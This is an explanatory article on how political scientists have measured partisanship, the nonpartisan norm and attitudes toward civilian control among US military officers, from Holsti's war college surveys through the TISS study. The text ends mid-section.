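# Measuring Partisanship and Political Attitudes in Military Officer Corps

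## What counts as partisanship in an officer corps

Democracies expect their armed forces to serve whichever party wins an election. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied whether military officers accept this, mostly by asking them and sometimes by observing their behavior. Most of this work concerns the United States, where two parties alternate in power and the same colonels and generals have to work for both. "Partisanship" can mean several things in these studies, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

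### Officers, ranks and war colleges

Officers are the members of a military who command. The United States had 235,575 of them on active duty in September 2025, about 18 percent of the force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A new Army officer starts as a second lieutenant and can rise through captain, major, lieutenant colonel and colonel to general. The Navy uses different names for the same ranks, ending in admiral. Lieutenants and captains make up 56 percent of all officers and typically lead between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels make up another 35 percent, and their units range from several hundred to several thousand people. Generals and admirals, known as general and flag officers, numbered 848. The remaining 9 percent are warrant officers, who do specialized technical work such as flying the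 Army's helicopters.

War colleges teach strategy and policy to fairly senior officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents. The Navy opened the first American one in 1884, and the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps later founded their own. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and the future of professional military education* puts students' service at 15 to 18 years, while the Army War College gives about 22 for its own students. War colleges are convenient for researchers because several hundred experienced officers, some of them future generals, are in one building and have time to fill in a questionnaire.

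Army War College students are a small and unusual group. There are about 380 of them, including reservists and civilian officials, while about 38,000 active-duty officers hold the two grades from which the college mainly recruits. Even a survey that every student answered would reach at most 1 percent of those officers, and no lieutenants.

### The norm and the written rules

The nonpartisan norm is the shared expectation that military members serve either party equally and keep their party preferences out of public and professional life. *Politicization of the Military* (Urben 2025) extends the norm to politicians, who should not use the military for partisan advantage, and to the public, who should not see it as belonging to a side. Heidi Urben is a retired Army colonel who teaches at Georgetown University, and her surveys of officers come up repeatedly in this literature.

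Alice Hunt Friend explained the reasons for the norm in *Military Politicization* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2017). A newly elected government inherits its generals from the last one. If it suspects them of favoring the other party, it cannot trust their advice or count on them to carry out its policy, and voters may doubt whether the governing party can control the military. The norm also protects officers, because a government has no partisan reason to cut the budget of a military that serves everyone alike or to interfere in its promotions.

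For a long time none of this was in writing. William Tecumseh Sherman, the Civil War general, thought an Army officer should not even form an opinion on party politics, and George Marshall, who led the Army in the Second World War, did not vote while in uniform. According to War on the Rocks' *It's Time to Revise Guidance On Political Activities*, detailed rules arrived only in 1969, with the first version of Defense Department Directive 1344.10. The 2008 version, the Department of Defense's *Political Activities by Members of the Armed Forces* (2008), is a good deal more relaxed than Sherman. Its authors encourage service members to vote, and they draw some rather fine lines:

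| On active duty, a member may | but may not |
| --- | --- |
| give money to a party or candidate | solicit political contributions from others |
| watch a party rally, out of uniform | speak at the rally or help to run it |
| put a political bumper sticker on a private car | put a large political sign on the same car |
| join a party's club and go to its meetings, out of uniform | hold an official position in the club |
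| write to a newspaper with a personal view of a candidate | publish an endorsement that solicits votes |

A catch-all clause covers anything that people might reasonably see as linking the department to a partisan activity. Violations are punishable under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for service members. Members who are not on active duty, including retirees, may do most of the activities in the right-hand column if they are out of uniform and give no impression of official backing.

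So the rules cover only part of the norm. An officer who votes in every primary, donates to a presidential candidate and has that candidate's sticker on the car has broken no rule, though Sherman would have disapproved. A researcher who finds the donation has learned the officer's preference but has not found a violation. Even a violation is not always defiance, because some service members do not know the rules. Wentling (2024), in *DOD failed to share rules on partisan politics before election season*, reported that the Pentagon had not passed the rules on to the troops that year. Urben describes formal teaching of the norm as episodic, given mostly at the service academies and then again on promotion to general or admiral.

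Article 88 of the same code applies only to commissioned officers. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a court-martial can punish an officer who uses "contemptuous words" against the president, the vice president, Congress, the defense secretary and certain other officials. Wigglesworth (2014), in *Article 88*, traces the ban to the Articles of War of 1775. Urben describes a 1993 case in which the Air Force reprimanded a major general who had called President Clinton "pot-smoking" and "womanizing" in a speech to a military audience.

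The offense under Article 88 is narrower than it sounds. According to the official explanation from the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice, even emphatic criticism in a political discussion is not chargeable unless it is personally contemptuous, and prosecutors should not ordinarily charge remarks made in a purely private conversation. "Congress" means the body, not its individual members. The target must also hold the office at the time, so an officer risks a court-martial under Article 88 for mocking the sitting president but not for mocking the challenger, though Directive 1344.10 might still cover the latter. Counts of Article 88 cases would therefore be a poor measure of partisanship.

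### Preference, belief, conduct and obedience

Four things tend to run together when people ask whether officers are partisan:

- what officers privately prefer, including their party identification (the party they say they belong to or lean towards) and how they vote;
- what they think is proper for an officer to say or do;
- what they do in public, on a stage, on a car or online;
- how they would act if someone with power over them gave a partisan order.

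Friend draws part of this distinction, between private and professional behavior, and also warns that individual officers' actions do not necessarily reflect the institution's orientation.

A hypothetical officer shows how much the four can differ. Lieutenant Colonel Walsh registered as a Republican at nineteen and has voted for the party ever since. Nobody at work knows. Walsh thinks officers should keep quiet about elections and has never donated, posted or argued about one. Shortly before an election, a Republican official asks Walsh to station soldiers outside polling places in a heavily Democratic part of town. Walsh refuses, and would also refuse a Democrat who asked for the same thing in a Republican part of town.

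Walsh would appear as a Republican in a survey of party identification and on the voter rolls. A questionnaire about norms would show a firm belief in staying out of politics, and a search of donations and social media would find nothing. All of these results would be correct, but the Republican registration would not have helped predict the refusal. Ambition or fear of the person asking might also lead an officer with no party to agree to send the soldiers.

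The example shows only that an officer's political preference does not always determine whether the officer obeys. Across thousands of officers, strong partisans might still be somewhat more likely to compromise their duty to favor their own side. Figures for party identification, such as the much-discussed rise among war college students between 1976 and 1996, cannot show whether they are.

Walsh also had an easy case legally. Under the U.S. Code's *Troops at polls* section, an officer who brings troops to a polling place commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, unless the troops are there to repel armed enemies. Military law punishes disobeying a command only if the command is lawful, and according to the Joint Service Committee's notes, a subordinate should not presume that an order to commit a crime is lawful.

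Many partisan orders would be harder to judge. In 2022 President Biden gave a speech on threats to democracy with two Marines in dress uniform standing behind him, and Urben notes that the administration chose this backdrop deliberately. Suppose an officer is ordered to supply the Marines and finds the order distasteful but cannot call it illegal. On Urben's account, service members must resist unlawful orders but may not choose which lawful orders to follow based on their own view of what is good for democracy, because that would undermine civilian control. Under the committee's notes, conscience or personal philosophy likewise does not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order. Refusal is therefore not always the nonpartisan response, and a survey question about "partisan orders" means little unless the researcher specifies the order.

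Public conduct is easier to see, though people read too much into it. On June 10, 2025, uniformed soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina cheered partisan lines in a speech by President Trump and booed references to his predecessor. In Defense One's *The military must remain nonpartisan. America depends on it* (2025), Urben wrote that the crowd had violated Directive 1344.10, and she blamed the soldiers' leaders most. She also warned against concluding that the whole active-duty military had joined the president's movement. She argued that soldiers' personal politics do not matter so long as they keep them private. That seems right as a statement of the norm, but strong private views may not stay private under pressure, which is one reason researchers keep measuring them.

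### Politicization and where it comes from

Politicization is a wider term than partisanship. Urben, drawing on Friend, applies it when the military actively or passively supports partisan causes, or when people perceive it as aligned with one party. Friend defines a politicized military more narrowly, as one that is loyal to a single party or consistently argues for partisan positions. The difference matters for measurement because, if perception is enough, a military can become politicized without any officer changing an opinion or breaking a rule.

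Some dispute that the word has a settled meaning. Defense One's *The Real Problem With 'Politicizing the Military'* (2020) raises the question of whether it refers to party activity, policy views, endorsements or running for office, and distinguishes the people who politicize from the people, willing or unwilling, whom they politicize.

Urben names three possible sources of politicization. Politicians politicize the military when they use its prestige, as both the Trump and Biden campaigns did in 2020 in advertisements showing uniformed officials who had not agreed to appear. Members of the military do so when they express partisan views in public, and retired generals do so when they endorse candidates. The public contributes when people want the military on their side and take "nonpartisan" to mean that it agrees with them. Urben assigns most of the blame to politicians, though how to divide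 it is disputed. Researchers can use surveys of officers to study the military's own contribution, but can learn very little from them about the other two sources.

### Reading a survey of officers

A sampling frame is the list or group from which a researcher draws respondents. A survey that uses a war college roster as its frame covers only officers whom the services have promoted several times and picked for further schooling, so its results may not hold for a 24-year-old lieutenant. The makeup of a frame can also change over time. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced a 90-day review of the war colleges. If the review changes who attends, a later survey at the same school would draw from a different population.

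The response rate is the share of people asked who answer. A low rate skews the results when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a class of 380 has 200 Republicans, and 60 percent of the Republicans return the form but only 40 percent of the others do. The researcher gets 192 forms, 120 of them from Republicans, and reports that 62.5 percent of the class is Republican. The true figure is under 53 percent, so the estimate is about ten points too high, even with a respectable-looking response rate of about half.

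Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer one is expected to give. Officers know they are expected to say that they should not criticize the president in public, so surveys probably overstate their support for that norm. The same pressure could lead some officers with firm party loyalties to call themselves independents. If admitting to a party becomes less embarrassing over the years, more officers will declare one even if nobody's views have changed.

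The law also limits what surveys can ask. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who polls service members about their choice of candidate, or publishes the results of such a poll, can face a fine and up to a year in prison. As written, the ban does not cover questions about party identification.

Even an accurate percentage of officers who identify with a party doesn't show why they do. Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, uses the example of officers who identify as Republicans more often than civilians do. Service may have made them Republicans, Republicans may be more likely to join, or some other trait, such as sex, race or home region, may be associated with both a military career and a Republican leaning. A researcher who surveys officers only once, twenty years into their careers, can't tell which explanation is right.

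## Surveys of officers' party identification since 1976

The best-known evidence that American officers have become more partisan comes from the war colleges, where the share of Republicans roughly doubled between 1976 and 1996. Republicans are the largest group in most later surveys. The shares of Democrats and independents vary from survey to survey, probably in large part because of differences in who answered and how researchers asked.

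In an older study, published in *Political Science Quarterly* in 1965, Paul Van Riper and Darab Unwalla examined the voting patterns of high-ranking officers. Their results can't serve as the first point in a series on party identification, because a general who considers himself an independent still has to choose a candidate when he votes.

### The war colleges, 1976–96

Over two decades, Ole Holsti, a political scientist at Duke University, surveyed officers attending the war colleges. In *A Widening Gap between the U.S. Military and Civilian Society?* (1998), he concluded that military leaders increasingly identified with conservative Republicanism. In 1976, about a third of the officers called themselves Republicans and 46 percent called themselves independents. By 1996, according to *A Politicized Military?* in The Wilson Quarterly, the share of Republicans had risen to 67 percent and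 the share of independents had fallen to 22 percent.

Few officers identified as Democrats in either 1976 or 1996. Urben puts the share who identified with any party in 1996 at 74 percent, which leaves about 7 percent for the Democrats after subtracting Republicans. In 1976 fewer than half identified with a party, and less than 17 percent were Democrats. Between those years the Republican share rose by about 34 points and the independent share fell by 24. The other ten points of the Republican gain must have come from Democrats and from officers who had given another answer or none.

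A change of that size is too large to be explained by sampling error. Even with only 100 officers in each year's sample, chance would account for a swing of at most about 13 points by the usual statistical standard.

Holsti thought such partisanship was probably without precedent in American history, but the officers he surveyed did not move steadily to the right. The "somewhat liberal" group shrank from 14 percent to 3 percent, while the "very conservative" group peaked at 17 percent in 1984 and fell to 10 percent by 1996. Some officers may have changed their party label more than their opinions. Jason Dempsey, an Army officer who later ran his own survey, told Mystery Pollster (2006), a blog about polling, that scholars in the 1950s and 1960s had described the military's conservatism as distinctly nonpartisan. A colonel with that outlook might have answered "independent" in 1976 and "Republican"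 in 1996.

Holsti's officers were also a select group. Kim (2021) objects in *Follow and Tweet* that Holsti's surveys and the TISS survey of 1998–99, which found eight Republicans for every Democrat among elite officers, missed officers who were then commanding units or working on staffs. This seems a fairly minor problem, since a colonel at a war college this year may be commanding a brigade in two years. The bigger omission is officers whom the services never send to a war college.

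### Two random samples of the Army

Dempsey set out to reach those people. In 2004, as a doctoral student at Columbia University, he drew names at random from the Army's personnel database and mailed out a multiple-choice questionnaire. He left out three groups:

- generals and command sergeants major, who were too few for him to guarantee confidentiality;
- the two lowest grades of private, who move around too much to reach by mail;
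- soldiers who were in a combat zone at the time.

The survey drew replies from 1,189 soldiers, 45 percent of those who were sent it. Weighting matched the sample's mix of ranks and backgrounds to the Army's, making it a much better sample than any war college could offer. About 63 percent of officers placed themselves on the conservative side of the scale, compared with 32 percent of enlisted soldiers.

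According to Columbia Magazine's *You and Whose Army?*, Dempsey did not have permission to ask directly about party affiliation, so he inferred it from the other answers. In The New Republic's *Private Opinions*, Dempsey wrote that two out of three officers identified with one of the two parties, compared with 37 percent of enlisted soldiers, and that the Republican leaning was strongest in the highest ranks. He estimated that 19 percent of lieutenants and 11 percent of colonels were Democrats.

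Jim Golby, an Army officer and political scientist who then taught at West Point, cited those figures in a comment for Washington Monthly but advised caution because Dempsey had produced them with an algorithm. One of Dempsey's own findings supports his caution. A third of the officers who gave consistently liberal answers on social and political issues still called themselves conservative, and Dempsey suspected that "conservative" was partly a cultural norm among officers. If officers' labels match their opinions that loosely, a researcher who infers their party from their opinions will sometimes be wrong, for example about a Republican who favors gun control.

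In 2009, Urben surveyed a random sample of Army officers up to the rank of colonel, and about 60 percent identified as Republicans. She also asked how strongly they identified with a party. "Most are weak partisans or independents," she told The World, a public radio program. In a review of her later book, *Party, Politics, and the Post-9/11 Army*, published by Air University, the reviewer likewise concluded from her surveys that officers mainly lean Republican or consider themselves weak Republicans.

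An officer who "leans" toward a party has usually identified as an independent first and chosen the party only when offered the choice. The same officer can appear as a Republican in one survey and an independent in another, depending on how researchers count leaners.

### National Defense University, 2015–20

The next surveys returned to sampling officers at military schools, chiefly those of National Defense University in Washington, which teaches senior officers from all the services. Bryant and Swaney (2017), in *Deconstructing the “Warrior Caste”*, surveyed 278 officers there between October 2016 and February 2017. Most were lieutenant colonels and colonels, or their naval equivalents, in year-long courses. The rest were new one-star generals and admirals who had recently taken a short course called Capstone. Few other surveys have included any generals.

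Of the 278 officers, 55 percent said they were Republicans, 10 percent Democrats, 32 percent independents and 3 percent Libertarians. Bryant and Swaney compared these figures with a Gallup estimate for the general public of 26 percent Republican, 29 percent Democrat and 40 percent independent. The officers were about twice as likely as the public to be Republicans and a third as likely to be Democrats. They were also 94 percent male, 89 percent white and 95 percent Christian, so comparing them with the general public is rather unfair.

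Bryant and Swaney were most interested in the number of independents, which was much higher than in earlier surveys. They suggested cautiously that officers might have been drifting away from the parties, as many civilians were, or might only have wanted some distance from the 2016 election, which took place in the middle of the survey.

Two other surveys from these years included both officers and West Point cadets. In 2015–16 Urben surveyed more than 500 people, mainly to study their use of social media. *Sound Off* (2017), an item on Military.com, reported that 54 percent were Republicans, 24 percent Democrats and 14 percent independents. Urben's *Like, Comment, Retweet* (2017) observed that fewer military elites appeared to identify as conservative and Republican than at any time in 30 years.

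Urben's sample included cadets, which makes it hard to know whether her findings hold for officers. Bryant and Swaney surveyed the same university about a year later without any cadets and found 10 percent Democrats and 32 percent independents, compared with Urben's 24 and 14 percent. Officers' party identification surely did not change that much in a year. Cadets are younger, and if Dempsey's estimates for lieutenants are any guide, more of them are Democrats. Urben also let respondents say which party they leaned towards, while Bryant and Swaney reported no leaners, which could account for much of the difference in independents.

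The latest of these surveys ran from December 2017 to March 2020. Bryant, Swaney and Urben (2021), in *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint*, gave an online questionnaire to 621 officers, most of them at National Defense University and the Army War College, and to 597 West Point cadets. They asked about party identification on a seven-point scale from "strong Democrat" to "strong Republican." They report that 20 percent of respondents were Democrats. About 55 percent were Republicans and 20 percent independents, as calculated from tables showing what percentage of each party's members agreed with various statements.

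These figures again combine cadets and officers, so the share of officers who were Republicans is uncertain. It would be 65 percent if 45 percent of the cadets were Republicans, but 51 percent if 60 percent of the cadets were.

### Which figures can be compared

| Survey | Respondents | Republican (%) | Democrat (%) | Independent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holsti, 1976 | Officers at war colleges | about 33 | under 17 | 46 |
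| Holsti, 1996 | Officers at war colleges | 67 | about 7 | 22 |
| Dempsey, 2004 | Random sample of Army officers up to colonel; party estimated | about 67 for both parties together | 19 of lieutenants, 11 of colonels | about 33 in neither party |
| Urben, 2009 | Random sample of Army officers up to colonel | about 60 | about 40 together with independents and others | |
| Urben, 2015–16 | 500 or more West Point cadets and National Defense University officers | 54 | 24 | 14 |
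| Bryant and Swaney, 2016–17 | 278 National Defense University officers, up to one-star general | 55 | 10 | 32 |
| Bryant, Swaney and Urben, 2017–20 | 621 officers and 597 West Point cadets | about 55 | 20 | about 20 |

Holsti's two rows are the most comparable, because the same researcher surveyed the same kind of officer at the same kind of school. Bryant and Swaney's survey comes closest to continuing them. It covered officers at a similar career stage, but at a different mix of schools and with some generals added. Taken at face value, Holsti's later row and Bryant and Swaney's survey show Republicans falling from 67 to 55 percent over twenty years and independents rising from 22 to 32 percent. But if half of the independents in 2016–17 leaned Republican, counting them as Republicans would bring the party's share to 71 percent, slightly above the earlier 67 percent.

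The two surveys that included cadets can be compared, with some care, and they show hardly any change in the share of Republicans. Neither should be combined with Holsti's to show a trend. Urben's 2009 survey and Dempsey's cover the same population, but Urben's figure is a count of answers and Dempsey's is an estimate.

Officers moved heavily towards the Republicans before 1996, and there is no sign of a return to the pattern of 1976, when independents were the largest group. In that sense, Urben's 2025 statement that the trend has persisted is fair. It is unclear whether the Republican share has declined since the 1990s.

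### How far off a survey could be

Researchers usually report a margin of error, which covers the luck of the draw. For a random sample, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. For Bryant and Swaney's Republicans, p is 0.55 and n is 278. The square root comes to about 0.030 and the margin to 0.058, or roughly 6 points. If they had picked their officers at random from a large population, they could be fairly confident that the true figure lay between 49 and 61 percent.

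However, the researchers did not choose officers at random. They approached those at certain schools, counted the ones who answered, and gave no response rate. If Republicans were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to answer, as in the invented class of 380, the true Republican share would be 45 percent. If everyone else were one and a half times as likely as Republicans to answer, it would be about 65 percent. Either error is bigger than the 6-point margin, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

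Nobody knows whether this bias existed, or in which direction. The timing is a reason to worry, since an officer who was sick of the election could easily have ignored the survey or ticked "independent" to be left alone.

The choice of school also matters. Bryant and Swaney saw a hint that women were more often Democrats, but only about 17 of the 278 respondents were women, too few to be sure. If women were more often Democrats, a survey at a school with more women would find more Democrats.

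### Polls of readers, troops and families

News stories about the politics of "the military" often cite polls that Military Times, a news organization for service members, has conducted of its readers for years. John McCain led Barack Obama by nearly three to one in its 2008 poll. Dempsey objected that the respondents tended to be whiter, older and more senior than the force as a whole. Subscribers are also likely to be planning military careers.

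This bias towards senior people sometimes makes the polls a decent guide to officers. When Military Times separated out senior officers in 2004, it reported 61 percent Republicans, 20 percent independents and 13 percent Democrats, close to what Urben found in the Army five years later. But the respondents were still readers who chose to answer, and the headline figures usually combine officers with enlisted members.

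Military Times (2013) reported that Republicans had fallen from 60 percent of respondents in 2004 to 41 percent, including a nine-point drop between 2008 and 2009, while independents had nearly doubled to 32 percent. The roughly 1,800 respondents were career-minded officers and mid-grade and senior enlisted members, two groups whose politics differ considerably. Inbody (2009), in *Grand army of the republic or grand army of the republicans?*, found that enlisted personnel were strongly independent compared with civilians.

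A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of officers and enlisted members could matter. Suppose 60 percent of officers and 30 percent of enlisted members are Republicans every year. A poll in which half the respondents are officers will show 45 percent Republicans. If officers make up only a fifth of the respondents the next year, the poll will show 36 percent, also a drop of nine points, even though nobody has changed party. Military Times may well have picked up a real change in those years, but the combined figure is not enough to establish it.

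Polls that include veterans and families measure officers' views even less well. A veteran may have been drafted into the Army in 1968 and served two years, and a spouse may never have served. Advocacy groups that poll their own members also select for people who care about a cause. These polls can show what military families want or how veterans might vote, but they are not useful for studying officers.

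### Who joins, who stays and who changes

Senior officers are more Republican than junior ones in every survey that reports results by rank. Urben offered three possible explanations, which Kim summarizes: officers who joined in different decades brought different politics, liberals leave the service sooner, or people become more conservative as they age.

Dempsey favored a generational explanation for why senior officers in 2004 were more Republican than junior ones. The senior officers had joined in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the public trusted Republicans on defense and many saw the Democrats as hostile to the military. Officers who joined after 2001 were almost as likely to be Democrats as Republicans. If he was right, the colonels of the 2020s should be more evenly split than those of 2004, unless the Democrats among them left early or changed their minds.

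Who joins also depends on background. Officers need a bachelor's degree, and they are whiter and better off than enlisted soldiers. Golby pointed out that when Dempsey weighted a group of civilians to resemble the Army or its officers on such traits, most of the political differences between the groups disappeared. Dempsey found that officers remained more conservative than enlisted soldiers after he allowed for race and gender, so background probably explains much, but not all, of the gap between them. The Army's reputation may also affect who joins, and Dempsey worried that if people came to see it as Republican, some would never apply.

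Golby (2011), in *Duty, honor... party?*, found a disproportionate number of conservatives among senior officers. His explanation emphasized who joins and who stays. In Washington Monthly, he described evidence that few liberals join the military and that those who do are more likely than others to leave once they have served the years they first signed up for.

Differences in who stays can change an officer corps a great deal. Take an invented cohort of 1,000 new lieutenants, none of whom ever changes party:

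| | At entry | Share who stay | Still serving as senior officers | Share of senior officers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 500 | 40% | 200 | 62% |
| Democrats | 250 | 20% | 50 | 15% |
| Independents | 250 | 30% | 75 | 23% |

Republican officers outnumbered Democrats two to one at the start and four to one at the end because Democrats left the Army at a higher rate. Someone who surveyed only the 325 officers who remained might wrongly conclude that the Army had turned young officers into Republicans.

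Golby had no cohort to follow for twenty years. According to Kim, Golby instead applied the Army's overall departure rate to the junior Republicans and Democrats in Urben's 2009 survey to project how many of each should remain at senior ranks. He then compared the projection with the senior officers in the same survey. In the invented cohort, an equal departure rate would leave about 81 Democrats, so finding only 50 would suggest that Democrats had left faster than others.

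The senior officers of 2009 had joined in the 1980s or early 1990s, so they were an earlier generation than that year's junior officers. If that generation was more Republican from the start, as Dempsey believed, the projection would overestimate the share of Democrats among senior officers even if officers of every party left at the same rate. Golby's argument therefore depends on the strong assumption that new officers' politics stayed roughly constant for two decades. He also said he could not identify why liberals left. They might dislike their colleagues' politics or have better job offers.

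About 70 percent of the officers in Urben's study reported no change of party, and she concluded that their attitudes form early in life and stay stable. This still leaves plenty of room for conversion, so it doesn't settle the matter in favor of Golby. If officers of every party in the invented cohort left at the same rate, only about 38 of the 325 who remained, or 12 percent, would have to become Republicans to produce the same senior ranks. People also misremember their old politics, and an officer who drifted from "independent" to "weak Republican" over fifteen years might honestly report no change.

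Other evidence suggests that some officers change their party identification. Dempsey described undecided cadets who assume they will become Republicans simply because they are at West Point. He also reported that Republican identification among senior Army officers dropped 16 percent between 2004 and 2006, during the Iraq war, while the share of Democrats had risen only from 11 to 13 percent by 2007. If the drop was real, it was too quick for retirements or a new generation of officers to explain, and most of the officers who left the Republicans did not become Democrats.

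Most likely, all of these things happen and their relative importance has changed over time. To separate them, a researcher would have to survey the same officers repeatedly from their first years as lieutenants, and keep surveying those who leave the military.

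## The Triangle Institute study and the gap between officers and civilians

In 1998 and 1999 the Triangle Institute for Security Studies (TISS), a consortium of three universities in North Carolina, tried to measure the civil-military gap, meaning the differences between officers and civilians in party, background, values and opinions. The questionnaire had more than 250 items, on subjects ranging from school prayer to who should plan the exit from a war. Researchers still reanalyze the answers, partly because nobody has repeated the survey on that scale. An article in War on the Rocks some twenty years later described it as more comprehensive than any before or since.

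### Why the researchers began

In July 1997 the journalist Thomas Ricks wrote in The Atlantic Monthly about Marines who had come to look down on civilian life. Later that year Defense Secretary William Cohen said in a speech at Yale that he wanted to prevent a "chasm" from developing between the military and civilian worlds. The draft had ended in 1973, and by the end of the 1990s fewer than a third of members of Congress were veterans.

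Many officers also despised President Clinton, who had avoided the draft as a young man and came to office promising to let gay people serve openly. Kohn (2002), in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States*, wrote that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who include the heads of the services, fought that plan. They floated rumors of mass resignations, encouraged retired officers to stir up opposition, and more or less openly negotiated a compromise with their commander in chief.

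Richard Kohn, a historian at the University of North Carolina, ran the TISS project with Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke. Both came to it with opinions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap* (2000) pointed out that Kohn had called in 1994 for a campaign to restore civilian control, and that Feaver had worked on Clinton's National Security Council staff. This background is relevant when Kohn and Feaver describe a result as worrying, but it doesn't make their percentages wrong.

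### Who answered the questions

Okros, Hill and Pinch (2008), in *Between 9/11 and Kandahar*, later gave an adapted version of the questionnaire to Canadian officers. They describe the main American groups as follows:

- about 1,100 "elite" officers, mostly at staff colleges, war colleges and the Capstone course for new generals and admirals;
- almost 1,000 civilian leaders, whom the researchers found in *Who's Who in America* and other directories, under headings such as clergy, media, labor and politics;
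- more than 1,000 members of the public, a random national sample who answered a shortened version by telephone.

The researchers surveyed cadets too, but the best-known results leave them out.

If the study had used directories with more business executives and fewer journalists and union officials, the civilian leaders would probably have been more Republican and the gap smaller. Officers also filled in a form at their school or on a computer, while members of the public spoke to an interviewer, and people tend to be more careful about what they admit to a live person. Small differences between officers and the public are therefore weak evidence that their views differ.

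Officers and civilian leaders differed in age, sex, race, income, education and religion, but according to Okros and colleagues none of these explained much of the difference in their opinions. This is in slight tension with Golby's point that weighting civilians to resemble the Army removed most of the political differences. But the two comparisons used different civilians, and people listed in *Who's Who* are unusual in ways that weighting by age and income would not capture.

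### Party and social views

About 64 percent of the elite officers were Republicans. Republicans outnumbered Democrats eight to one, which implies that only about 8 percent were Democrats. These party figures are close to those from Holsti's 1996 survey. Two thirds of the officers called themselves somewhat or very conservative, and 4 percent called themselves liberal.

Their views on particular issues were less uniform. Okros and colleagues give these figures for the American officers:

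| Policy | Officers in favor (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Permit prayer in public schools | 74 |
| Restrict handgun sales | 69 |
| Leave abortion decisions to women and their doctors | 65 |
| Encourage mothers to stay at home with their children | 51 |
| Bar homosexuals from teaching in public schools | 44 |
| Redistribute income to the poor | 24 |
| Ban the death penalty | 10 |

On open service by gay men and lesbians, 76 percent of officers were opposed, while civilian leaders tended to be in favor.

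The Christian Science Monitor's *America's military*, published in 2000, used the handgun and abortion results to argue that officers were not so conservative after all. It compared those results with national polls in which 56 percent of the public favored handgun controls and 57 percent wanted abortion to stay legal in most circumstances. The officers look more liberal than the public on both issues, but the national polls used different questions from the officer survey. Leaving a decision to "women and their doctors" sounds gentler than keeping abortion legal, and the wording alone could account for an eight-point difference.

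The comparison on censorship is worse because a parent could easily hold both of the views it contrasts. Officers strongly opposed banning books that advocated homosexuality or communism, while more than half the public wanted to keep "books containing dangerous ideas" out of public school libraries.

TISS surveyed its own sample of the public, which allows a fairer comparison. Feaver told The Christian Science Monitor that on many issues the military stood "squarely between" elite civilians and the general public. Whether officers look conservative therefore depends on the comparison group. They were well to the right of civilian leaders, but the TISS report described them as not quite as conservative as the public. Air & Space Forces Magazine asked who was out of step with whom.

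### What officers thought of civilians

The survey gave some support to what Ricks had written about contempt. According to *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint*, 77 percent of the military leaders thought civilians would benefit from adopting more military values and customs. Between 94 and 97 percent applied each of the words "hard-working," "disciplined," "loyal" and "honest" to military culture. They rated civilians much less favorably. Forty-two percent saw the decline of standards and morals as a very serious threat to national security.

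Civilian leaders also worried about the country's morals, but they did not think military values were the solution. Each group expressed general respect for the other. Officers had more confidence in government institutions than the civilian leaders did, but less in the people running them. Only 40 percent of officers thought political leaders shared the public's values, and 49 percent thought partisan politics, rather than national security, often motivated civilians' instructions to the military.

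That last figure may reflect partisanship, with Republican officers complaining about a Democratic president, or simply cynicism about politicians of all kinds.

### How far generals should push

The results that most troubled the TISS researchers had nothing to do with morals. The questionnaire listed decisions that a president must make about sending troops abroad and asked what senior officers should do about each one: be neutral, advise, advocate or insist. The share who chose "insist" was:

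- 50 percent for setting rules of engagement, which say when troops may use force;
- 52 percent for developing an exit strategy;
- 63 percent for deciding what kinds of units to send;
- 67 percent for ensuring that clear political and military goals exist.

Officers generally thought military leaders should stay neutral or just advise on whether to intervene and what the goals should be. Only 9 percent disagreed that civilian officials should have the final say on using force. But most officers wanted a great deal of control over how to fight a war.

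Concern about casualties may partly explain this, since officers who expect the country to tolerate few losses have good reason to want a say in the plan. The researchers asked how many American deaths would be acceptable in a mission to stop Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction. Officers put the number at about 5,000, civilian leaders at about 17,000, and members of the public who had never served at more than 25,000.

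It is also hard to know what officers meant by "insist." One might have meant raising the exit strategy at every meeting until somebody answers, and another refusing to plan the operation without one. The researchers did not ask what a general should do after the president has heard the argument and said no, which is when civilian control is at stake. Almost half of the officers said they would leave the military if their senior leaders failed to stand up for what was right in military policy. Resigning is not disobedience, but a president who expects many officers to resign may well back down.

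When asked directly, 93 percent of the American officers agreed that civilian control of the military was absolutely safe and secure. Yet 53 percent also agreed that in wartime civilian leaders should let the military take over running the war. Okros and colleagues suspect that the officers answered the first question the way they thought they should. This looks like social desirability bias, and if so, questions with a less obvious "correct" answer are a better guide to what officers thought.

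### One survey under one president

The officers answered the survey between the fall of 1998 and the spring of 1999. In those months the House of Representatives impeached Clinton for lying under oath and obstructing justice in connection with an affair, and the Senate acquitted him. Many civilians also doubted politicians' honesty that winter. The researchers would have needed to ask officers the same questions under a Republican president to tell whether they distrusted civilian leaders in general or only Clinton.

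The survey could not show on its own that the gap was growing either, although many people read it that way. The Duke Chronicle ran its 1999 article under the headline *Study finds growing military civilian gap*, but in the article Kohn said the team had found no direct evidence that the gap was widening, only historical reasons to suspect it. The researchers could measure trends on the older questions they had repeated, but they had no earlier answers to compare with for questions that were new in 1998. Holsti, who joined the project, had already found that military and civilian leaders moved apart in ideology between 1976 and 1996, though they had started to converge on some issues.

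Like a single survey of party identification, the Triangle Institute study could not show whether the military changes how people think or attracts people who already think that way.

### Superiority and civilian control

For twenty years scholars deplored the finding that officers thought their culture superior without showing that it did any harm. Brooks and Grewal (2022), in *Twice the Citizen*, tried to find out. They reasoned that officers who think military culture superior will have less confidence in the civilians who lead them, and will therefore favor three ways of weakening civilian control:

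- constraining civilians, by appealing to the public or to other powerful people;
- contesting their decisions, by insisting that they follow the military's advice;
- limiting their authority, by claiming some areas of policy for the military.

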